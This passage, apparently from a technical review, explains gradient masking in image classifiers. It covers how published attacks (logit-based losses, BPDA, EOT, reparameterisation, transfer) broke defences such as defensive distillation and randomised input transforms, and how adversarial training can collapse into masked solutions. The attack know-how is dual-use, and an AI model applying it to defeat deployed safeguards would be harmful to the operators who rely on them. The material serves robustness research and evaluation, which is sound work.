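The simplest repair is to undo the change of temperature. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before the softmax and adapted an existing attack that changes a few pixels completely. Distillation had cut that attack's success rate to 0.45%. The adapted version made the distilled network classify 96.4% of images as a digit chosen in advance, changing 36 of the 784 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that this comparison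 slightly favours the ordinary network, because they had tuned the attack to distilled ones.

In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they left out the softmax altogether. The attack looks for an image x′ that is close to the original and makes this loss small:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

Here t is the label the attacker wants. The loss is positive while another class has a higher logit than t, and reaches zero when t's logit equals the highest of the others. The constant κ sets how far past the boundary the attack should go. In the two-class example, the loss starts at 220 and its gradient is ∇ₓ(z₁ − z₂), without the factor p₂ that rounded to zero. The gap between the logits is large, but their slopes have grown by roughly the same factor, so the distance to the boundary, which is about the gap divided by the slope, hardly changes.

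This attack succeeded on every image, under three different measures of distance. Distilled networks needed somewhat larger perturbations than ordinary ones. For a randomly chosen wrong label, the average ℓ2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Temperature doesn't seem to be the reason, since its correlation with distance was −0.05 across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack's success rate, by contrast, had fallen from 91% at temperature 1 to 0.5% at temperature 100.

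The older attack still fails on distilled networks when it runs on logits, but for a different reason. It compares how much changing a pixel raises the target class's logit with how much it raises all the others, and gives every change equal weight. If an unlikely class's logit rises from −100 to −90, its probability is still practically zero, but the attack may reject the pixel because of that increase. Distillation makes these irrelevant changes 100 times larger.

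An attacker can also recover the gradient by changing the label in the loss. Ordinary FGSM raises the loss for the true class, while a targeted version lowers the loss for a wrong class. In the two-class example, the targeted loss is −ln p₂ and its gradient is p₁ · ∇ₓ(z₁ − z₂). Since p₁ is 1, this gradient doesn't vanish, and a step against it is the step that ordinary FGSM failed to take. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, argue that distillation therefore blocks untargeted attacks but can't block even simple targeted ones.

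This seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's finding that an earlier targeted attack on the same kind of loss got zero gradients from distilled networks. The difference may come from how the software computes ln p₂. If it computes p₂ first, it rounds p₂ to zero before taking the logarithm, whereas computing ln p₂ directly from the logits gives about −220 and a usable gradient.

Distilled networks still resisted FGSM after their logits were divided by T, even though the division should restore FGSM's gradient too. Carlini and Wagner said they couldn't explain this, and the two-class arithmetic doesn't explain it either.

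A fix that works on one saturated network may fail on another. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a later defence whose largest logit was usually near 0 while the others were near −200. The logits resembled those of a distilled network, but dividing them by a constant wasn't enough, and the researchers concluded that they needed a loss designed for that defence.

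Papernot and McDaniel, who designed defensive distillation, acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that the original method destroys the gradients that attacks such as FGSM need "instead of reducing the model's error". They also wrote that adversarial examples made on an undefended surrogate get past it.

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Katzir and Elovici go further and claim that a defence can't block targeted attacks without making the network untrainable, because training relies on the same gradients. But a defender can train a network normally and then put a step with no useful gradient in front of it. Athalye and colleagues call a gradient shattered if it doesn't exist or is incorrect. This can be caused by numerical failures like the one in distillation, or by operations that round or cut up their input.

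Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. Pixels of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 0.7, so the slope there is zero. At 0.75 the output jumps to 0.8, and the slope doesn't exist. The attacker's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even though raising the pixel by 0.1 would change what the classifier receives.

Rounding is also common in networks that nobody designed as a defence. Developers quantise models, storing their numbers with 8 or even 4 bits, to fit them on phones and other small devices. In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that standard gradients can vanish in heavily quantised networks and make them look robust. They base this warning on the mathematics of rounding rather than on an attack experiment.

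Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the general form of the attack that Athalye's group used on thermometer encoding: the attacker runs the real model forwards, but replaces the troublesome layer with a smooth one when computing the gradient. If the layer g returns an image close to the one it received, the easiest replacement is a layer that does nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

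In the rounding example, suppose the loss rises with the rounded pixel and ε is 0.1. BPDA takes the slope of the loss at 0.7 and passes it back as if rounding hadn't happened, so the attacker raises the original pixel. With steps of 0.02, the first four steps raise it from 0.66 to 0.74, and the rounded value stays at 0.7. The fifth raises it to 0.76, so the rounded value jumps to 0.8 and the loss rises. Individual steps can be slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more of them than an ordinary gradient attack.

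The attack has to run the real defence in the forward pass so that it responds to what the defence actually does. When Athalye's group used the smooth replacement in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times weaker on one defence and failed completely on another.

Thermometer encoding has the same problem in a more elaborate form. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, with a one for each tenth it exceeds. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a ramp that rises as the pixel passes the threshold. The designers' own attack had left a CIFAR-10 network defended only by the encoding with 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues' attack, BPDA, reduced accuracy to 1% at about half that ε and to 0% at the full value.

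Another group of defences altered ImageNet photographs before classifying them. Some reduced the number of colour levels or applied JPEG compression, and Athalye's group attacked these by using the do-nothing replacement. Others removed random pixels and filled them in again, or rebuilt the photograph from small patches of clean images. The attack on these had to handle randomness as well as non-differentiability. The strongest of these defences kept over 60% accuracy in its designers' tests but 0% in those by Athalye's group.

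### Stochastic gradients and EOT

A randomised defence makes new random choices each time it classifies an image. The attacker can compute a correct gradient for one set of choices, but the defence will make different ones when it classifies the finished adversarial example. The perturbation may then exploit a version of the network that the defence never uses again.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a perturbation that works for most of the random choices. If t is a random transformation, the attacker maximizes the average loss over t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

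∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

Averaging gradients over random draws helps for the same reason as in an ensemble attack. If the random part of each gradient is perpendicular to the part common to all draws and three times as long, the gradient from one draw has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the common part. Averaging ten independent draws raises this to about 0.73, and averaging 100 raises it to about 0.96.

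Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random but is more likely to keep those with large values. Its designers tested it only with single-step attacks, each based on one random draw. Athalye and colleagues used an iterative attack that averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, accuracy was below 10%. They also had to fix a numerical fault in the defence, which divided by numbers close to zero and made the gradients explode.

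A second randomised defence resized each ImageNet photograph to between 299 and 330 pixels across, then placed it at random in a frame 331 pixels across. That gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers attacked a small, fixed selection of them, after which the network was still 32.8% accurate, and called an attack over many more "computationally impossible". Their perturbations had overfitted to the selection, much as PGD can overfit to a surrogate. EOT draws new combinations at each step, so it doesn't need to try them all. It reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. An attack again counted as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

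### Vanishing or exploding gradients and reparameterisation

Some defences try to clean an image by repeating a step many times before classifying it. To differentiate through this procedure, the attacker has to multiply the slopes of all the steps. If each slope is 0.9, the product after 1,000 steps is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If each is 1.1, the product is about 10⁴¹, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. A small difference in the slopes can therefore make the gradient vanish or explode, even though every operation is differentiable.

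PixelDefend uses a generative model, which has learned how probable different images are, to clean an image before classification. It searches for a highly probable image within ε of the input and passes that to the classifier. Its designers considered an attack on the whole system impractical because gradients would vanish and the attack would need too much computation. BPDA avoids differentiating through the search, and it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%, from the 46% the designers had reported.

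Reparameterisation is another way to avoid the search. Let g be the cleaning procedure. The attacker finds a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then writes the image x as h(z) and changes z rather than x. Since g has no effect on h(z), the classifier f returns f(h(z)), and the attacker can compute the gradient without going through g.

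Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST, suits this method. Its generator G is a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. The defence searches for the z whose picture is closest to the input, then classifies that picture. The attacker can use G as h and look for a z whose picture resembles the original digit but gets the wrong label. Athalye's group found such pictures. Because G can produce them exactly, a perfect search by the defence would return them unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel them.

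The real search uses gradient descent and sometimes returns a different picture from the one it was given, which spoils the attack. The researchers therefore built a second attack with BPDA, which succeeded only 45% of the time. Some of Defense-GAN's remaining accuracy thus depends on errors in its search, and a better attack might reduce it further.

### How common masking was at ICLR 2018

Of the seven ICLR 2018 defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and Defense-GAN partially, under the conditions that each defence's designers had set. These are the results for the seven defences without added adversarial training:

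| Defence | Main cause of masking | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
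| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | – | 55% |

The figures come from different datasets and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Local intrinsic dimensionality detects adversarial examples by measuring how far an input is from its neighbours, and its designers didn't propose it as a defence. Evading it required no gradient repair, because an attack that ignored the detector still produced examples that evaded it when the original classifier got them wrong with high confidence.

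The other two of the nine defences in the study used adversarial training and didn't obfuscate their gradients. Their designers made more modest claims, which the new attacks couldn't disprove.

### Zero gradients without a defence

Saturation can also occur in an ordinary network. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They trained six kinds of model without any defence, and believe they were the first to report gradient masking in such models. One of them, a small convolutional network called ResNet-20, classified 99.98% of clear validation images correctly. When they ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles, the network's gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000.

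The arithmetic is the same as in distillation. For one image of a mark, the ResNet-20's two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The gap of 97.8 gives the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the researchers found became zero. 32-bit arithmetic can only just represent a number this small. Below about 10⁻³⁸ it loses precision, and some software and hardware round such numbers to zero. A similar image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, and its gradient did not become zero.

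No one had raised the temperature here. Separating clear marks from blank bubbles is easy, and cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. The researchers add that some graphics processors default to a less precise number format, which can make zero gradients more frequent. They didn't test 64-bit arithmetic, which can store numbers as small as 10⁻⁴³.

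The researchers repaired the attack with a loss based on the difference between the logits. The original version of this loss divides the difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, but a ballot classifier has only two classes, so it has no third logit. They therefore dropped the division, which leaves an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's loss. The table gives accuracy under APGD, a variant of PGD, with each loss. "Marginal marks" are images close to the border between filled and empty, which the researchers added to some of the training sets.

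| Network | Loss | ε = 4/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, trained on clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, marginal marks added | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, marginal marks added | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
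| | Logit difference | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace a filled bubble with an empty one, so an accuracy of 100% must mean the attack failed. The first ResNet-20 kept 99.5% accuracy at 16/255 under the repaired attack, so masking doesn't account for all of its apparent robustness at small budgets, though it does for the second ResNet-20. The linear support vector machine gave the same results with either loss, and the two transformers gave nearly the same results, except for one of them at the smallest budget.

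## How can adversarial training produce gradient masking?

Adversarial training tests a network against one particular attack, so it can lower the loss by making that attack work badly instead of making the network resist perturbations. This can happen when the learned weights bend the loss surface close to each image. An attacker can still compute the gradient exactly, because adversarial training adds no rounding, randomness or cleaning step, but the gradient can be a poor guide to which perturbations will fool the network.

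### Two ways to reach a low loss

Adversarial training tries to solve a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no pixel of δ exceeds ε

The inner part looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss on image x the most. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to make that worst loss small on average over the training images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program runs an attack instead. Ten steps of PGD need ten times as many gradient computations as FGSM, so early adversarial training used FGSM to save time:

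min_θ E[ L(θ, x + δ_FGSM, y) ]

The FGSM perturbation, δ_FGSM, depends on the weights that the program is training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that this objective has at least two very different kinds of minimum. At a robust minimum, the highest loss anywhere in the budget is small, and the single step comes close to it:

L(θ, x + δ_FGSM, y) ≈ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

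At what they call a degenerate minimum, a much higher loss exists within the budget, but the single step doesn't find it:

L(θ, x + δ_FGSM, y) ≪ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)

Suppose an image has one pixel, which the attacker can move by up to one unit in either direction. At the original value, the loss is 0.1 and slopes gently upwards to the right. It peaks at 0.3 a short way along, then falls back to 0.1 at the right-hand edge of the allowed range. To the left, it dips slightly and then climbs to 5 at the edge. FGSM uses the slope at the original value, so it moves the pixel one unit to the right, where the loss is 0.1. A robust network with a loss of 0.1 across the whole range would have the same training loss on this image.

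### The ImageNet experiment

Tramèr and colleagues tested an adversarially trained version of Inception v3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier. Kurakin's team had trained it by replacing half the images in each batch with single-step adversarial examples, using perturbation budgets of up to 16/256. They generated these examples with targeted FGSM, aimed at the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. This avoids label leaking, in which a network learns to recognise the true label from the perturbation, which can happen because ordinary FGSM uses that label to compute it.

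The test used 10,000 images and ε = 16/256. The trained network's error on clean images was 22.0%, the same as the undefended version's. Its own single-step attack raised this only to 26.6%, but perturbations from an undefended Inception v4 raised it to 36.3%. The table gives the error rates for each combination of networks, rounded to whole percentages:

| Network that supplied the gradient | Error of undefended v3 | Error of trained v3 | Error of undefended v4 |
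|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended v3 | 70% | 36% | 39% |
| Trained v3 | 36% | 27% | 31% |
| Undefended v4 | 44% | 36% | 60% |

Each undefended network does worst under its own gradient, as one would expect. The trained network does best under its own.

Adversarial training made the network more robust, but much less than one would conclude from the white-box attack. The single-step white-box attack raised the undefended v3's error by 47.6 percentage points and the adversarially trained one's by 4.6, a reduction of about 90%. The v4 perturbations raised the undefended v3's error by 21.8 points, to 43.8%, and the adversarially trained one's by 14.3, a reduction of only about a third.

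Perturbations made on the trained network were also weaker against other networks, causing 31% error on Inception v4 compared with 39% for perturbations made on the undefended v3. Training had therefore made the attack itself worse. If it had only taught the network to recognise single-step perturbations, those perturbations should still have fooled other networks as often as before.

Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in Inception-ResNet v2, a larger classifier. Adversarial training cut its error under its own single-step attack from 50.7% to 21.4%. Its error under the most successful of 20 transferred attacks fell only from 44.4% to 34.5%.

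### Curvature instead of flatness

To check for a degenerate minimum, the researchers measured the approximation ratio, which compares the loss after a single step with the loss after a strong iterative attack. A higher ratio means the single step comes closer to the worst case. The ratio was 19% for the undefended Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The single-step and multi-step perturbations also became less alike, with the cosine between them falling from 0.13 to 0.02.

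Saturation could also make a single step fail, but it would shrink the gradient, as it did in the distilled networks. The average length of the gradient was larger on the adversarially trained network (0.17) than on the undefended one (0.10). The trained network's loss therefore rises more steeply at the image, but a step along the gradient to the edge of the perturbation budget increases it little, so the loss surface must bend somewhere in between.

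The researchers also searched for mutually perpendicular directions that lie close to the gradient and fool the network. At budgets of 10/256 and above, they found none for about 80% of the images tested on the adversarially trained Inception v3. For most of the remaining images, they found at least 90. This result is consistent with gradient masking but doesn't prove it, because the network might be truly robust on the images with no such directions.

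### A random step before the gradient step

If the misleading curvature is confined to the area around the image, an attacker can avoid it by computing the gradient somewhere else. Tramèr and colleagues added a random step of size α before the gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

In the one-pixel example, a random move of half a unit to the left puts the attacker on the slope that leads to a loss of 5. A move to the right doesn't help, so the attack works half the time. On ImageNet, the researchers used the least-likely-class version with α = ε/2 and compared it with two gradient steps of size ε/2. These are the error rates:

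| Network | No attack | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step needs no extra gradient computation and leaves only half the perturbation budget for the gradient step, yet it more than doubled the white-box error rate on the adversarially trained Inception v3. That rate rose to 64.8%, far above the 36.3% achieved by the v4 perturbations.

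On the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient. The researchers concluded that the network's local gradients are "worse than random directions" for finding adversarial examples. On the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, however, two gradient steps worked better than starting with a random step. The random step also helped against both undefended networks, so ordinary training seems to leave the loss surface somewhat rough near the images too.

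Tramèr and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and several architectures. All the error rates below are for adversarially trained networks. The last column gives the error rate under the strongest of several FGSM attacks from undefended surrogates.

| Architecture | Approximation ratio before and after adversarial training | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | Best transferred FGSM |
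|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 17%, 0% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B, convolutional with input dropout | 25%, 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 23%, 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C, convolutional | 25%, 0% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D, fully connected | 49%, 16% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

The transferred attacks did worse than FGSM only on the network trained with input dropout, which deletes random pixels and so varies the perturbations much as a random step would. Architecture D learned a nearly linear function, so a single step was more accurate on it. On architecture C, a transferred perturbation beat even the random-step attack, so one random step isn't always enough to make a white-box attack effective.

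In a related MNIST test, the gradient itself contained information about the correct digit. The researchers applied FGSM with ε = 1, which replaces the whole image with the signs of its gradient. An adversarially trained network still classified 43% of the resulting images correctly.

A defender might respond by training on the random-step attack. In the paper's MNIST experiment, a network trained this way classified over 90% of random-step examples correctly but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack. The paper proposes ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training perturbations from other networks whose weights stay fixed.

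### Catastrophic overfitting

These results made single-step training look hopeless, but Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that it can produce robust networks. They started each FGSM step from a random point anywhere in the budget and trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Then they attacked the networks with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

| Start of the training attack | Step size | Accuracy under PGD |
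|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| Original image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 38.86% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD, for comparison | – | 50.69% |

PGD might also have failed to find adversarial examples on the networks that look robust here. Wong and colleagues ruled this out for small networks by using an exact solver, which can prove that no adversarial example exists within the allowed perturbation size. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, they proved 96.8% accuracy for a network trained with single steps and 96.7% for one trained with PGD, so single-step training can reach a robust minimum.

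The zeros in the table appear because the network gains robustness for a while and then suddenly loses all of it, often within one epoch (one pass through the training images). Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training just before it happens preserves some of the robustness.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded this collapse in a CIFAR-10 run. Around epoch 23, the network moved from a partly robust solution to a degenerate one. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, PGD had never raised the average loss more than 5% above what FGSM achieved, so FGSM's single step had approximated PGD well.

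FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere in the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds with what they call gradient alignment:

E[ cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ], where η is a random point in the budget

The value is 1 if the loss is linear across the perturbation budget and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated. This value dropped sharply at the collapse. The same failure also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so it doesn't require a deep network.

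Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help because the training perturbations need to cover the whole budget, whereas plain FGSM produces only its corners, where every pixel has moved by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed this explanation. To test it, they trained a network with PGD but moved every finished perturbation to a corner. The network kept 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

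Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation, and the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. The recommended step of 1.25ε often overshoots the limit, so the projection cuts it back. The resulting perturbation has, on average, about the same ℓ2 length as one that moves every pixel by 7/255 instead of 8/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did about as well as the random start, with 45.35% accuracy compared with 45.60%. With the full step of 8/255, its accuracy was 36.35%. All three figures come from runs with early stopping.

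If this is right, the random start only postpones the failure to larger budgets, and the experimental results are consistent with that. Plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255. Adding a random start extended this to 9/255, but accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point have different directions. Of the fast methods they compared, it was the only one that didn't collapse at large budgets.

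### Remedies and explanations since 2025

Researchers have continued to propose remedies. *SORA* (2026) proposes a new fast training method and groups earlier remedies by whether they add randomness, add a penalty, adapt the step size or start the attack from a better point.

Researchers have also proposed new explanations for the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that some single-step perturbations lower the loss they are meant to raise, and that a few of these "abnormal" examples appear before the collapse. It proposes penalizing them. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsing network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial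 Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern.

These explanations leave open why training doesn't recover. To investigate this, Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00 over the same interval.

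Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, and measured the loss along a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, while 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. This is direct evidence that a robust network and a degenerate one can have nearly the same training loss.

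A weak iterative attack would also fail to reveal the collapse. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. Pan adds this to a training method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. The table compares it with other methods by accuracy at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of them black-box. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

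| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Noise and a penalty on abnormal examples | 47.38% | 22.74% | 8.74% |
| LIET, an earlier fast method | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

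Plain FGSM doesn't score zero here because the benchmark keeps the weights from the epoch with the best validation accuracy. The averages also hide failed runs. On Tiny-ImageNet, the scores for the penalty on abnormal examples have a standard deviation of 11.65 points, larger than their mean, which suggests that only some runs collapsed.

The best fast methods now match multi-step training on these datasets, but there is no guarantee that a given run won't collapse. Half of Pan's CIFAR-10 runs failed without the resets and none of four failed with them, though a true failure rate as high as 53% could still produce that result. The resets rely on validation accuracy under PGD, which stayed high in one collapsed run without resets after the model had lost its robustness on the test images.

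### Masking in TRADES

Training with more attack steps makes a degenerate solution harder to reach, because the gradients have to be misleading over a sequence of steps instead of just one. Such a solution is still possible, since any attack that only approximates the inner maximum can fall far short of it.

TRADES is a widely used multi-step method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It minimises

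L(θ, x, y) + β · max_δ KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the network's output f under attack, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant β weights the second term.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 repeatedly, with β = 3 and a ten-step training attack, changing only the random seed. Some runs were normal and others had masked gradients. These are the accuracies for one of each:

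| Attack | Normal run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square, a black-box query attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack, which includes Square | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The masked run has higher accuracy on clean images and under PGD, so a researcher who selects networks by PGD accuracy would choose the wrong one. The Square attack reveals the masking because it uses only the network's outputs, yet lowers accuracy much more than PGD does.

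Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square. With β = 1, all ten CIFAR-100 runs at each batch size they tried were masked. With β = 3, all ten were masked at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. With β = 6, one run was masked at 128 and none at the larger sizes. Higher learning rates also made masking more common.

CIFAR-10 was much less affected, with one masked run in six at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. In the original TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a momentum attack was 51.26% at β = 1 and 57.95% at β = 6. The masking counts therefore give little reason to doubt the result at β = 6, though the training settings weren't identical.

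Li and colleagues attribute the masking to the KL term in the TRADES loss. The attack searches for perturbations that increase the difference between the clean and perturbed outputs, while training adjusts the network to reduce it. The network can overfit to this attack and reach a point where gradient-based attacks have difficulty changing its output. In the epoch when masking began, the gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches, while that of the clean loss stayed fairly steady. In some later epochs, the network classified perturbed training images better than clean ones. TRADES also resembles logit pairing, a method that matched the logits of clean and perturbed images and that researchers abandoned because it could mask gradients.

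To detect the problem during training, they used the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an attack that ends at the image xᵏ, it is

FOSC = ε · ‖∇ₓL(xᵏ)‖₁ − (xᵏ − x) · ∇ₓL(xᵏ)

The first term is the largest value the second could take within the budget. FOSC is zero if the attack has pushed every pixel as far as the budget allows in the direction given by the local gradient, and large if the gradient at the end point still points toward a different perturbation. In a masked run, FOSC rose sharply in an epoch when PGD accuracy barely changed.

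Some masked runs recovered without intervention after an unusually large weight update. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever FOSC passed a threshold. Across the affected seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in normal runs, while accuracy under PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%.

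## Why does the surrogate's gradient work when the target's own gradient fails?

Masking spoils the target's gradient but doesn't affect the gradient of a separate surrogate network, so a transfer attack can beat a white-box attack on a masked target. This works only if adversarial examples remain within the perturbation budget and the surrogate's gradient points roughly towards them.

### A linear example

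Suppose a target has two classes and a flat decision boundary at a distance of 0.5 from an image. Let n be a direction of length 1 that points along the shortest way across. The gap between the two logits is 220 at the image, as in the distilled network described earlier, and falls steadily to zero at the boundary. After a perturbation δ, the gap is

d(x + δ) = 440 · (0.5 − n · δ)

The label changes once n · δ exceeds 0.5. When the logit gap is 220, the computer rounds the wrong class's probability to zero, so the gradient of the loss is also zero.

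A white-box attacker who follows that gradient doesn't move the image at all, however large the budget. A random step is little better, because in 784 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.036 with n. Even a random step toward the boundary would need a length of about 14 to reach it.

If a surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with n, each unit of movement along it brings the image 0.3 closer to the boundary, and the rest of the movement is sideways. The perturbation crosses the boundary at a length of 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67.

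A white-box attacker can also fix the attack by following the gradient of the logit gap instead of the loss. That gradient isn't zero, and stepping against it moves the image straight along n, so the attack crosses at 0.5. A simple targeted step would also work, as Katzir and Elovici showed for distilled networks.

| Budget (ℓ2) | Target's loss gradient | Transfer | Repaired white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
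| Below 0.5 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 0.5 to 1.67 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Above 1.67 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The target is robust on this image only when the budget is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1.67, an evaluator who tried the loss gradient and the transfer attack would wrongly count the image as robust.

The same arithmetic gives accuracies for a whole test set. Suppose the logit gap is 220 on every image, the distance to the boundary varies evenly from 0 to 2 across the images, and the budget is 1. The loss gradient is zero on every image, so following it leaves accuracy at 100%. Transfer succeeds on images within 0.3 of the boundary, which are 15% of the total, so accuracy falls to 85%. The repaired attack succeeds on every image within 1 of the boundary, so accuracy falls to 50%. Transfer shows that the 100% figure was wrong, but it finds less than a third of the errors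 that the repaired attack finds.

### Alignment with the way to the boundary

The first-order formula for transfer uses the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's own loss gradient. In the linear example the target's gradient is zero, so this cosine is undefined, and the formula predicts that no attack will raise the loss. This is correct for very small perturbations, because the loss is flat around the image, but not for perturbations long enough to leave the flat region.

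The cosine can also be misleading when it is defined. In the one-pixel example of a degenerate minimum, the loss slopes gently upwards to the right but reaches 5 at the left-hand edge of the budget. A surrogate whose gradient points left has a cosine of −1 with the target's gradient, the lowest possible value, yet its perturbation succeeds. A surrogate with a cosine of 1 would send the attacker right, and the attack would fail as the white-box attack does. Something similar must have happened on the adversarially trained Inception v3, where perturbations from another network caused more errors than a step along the Inception model's own gradient.

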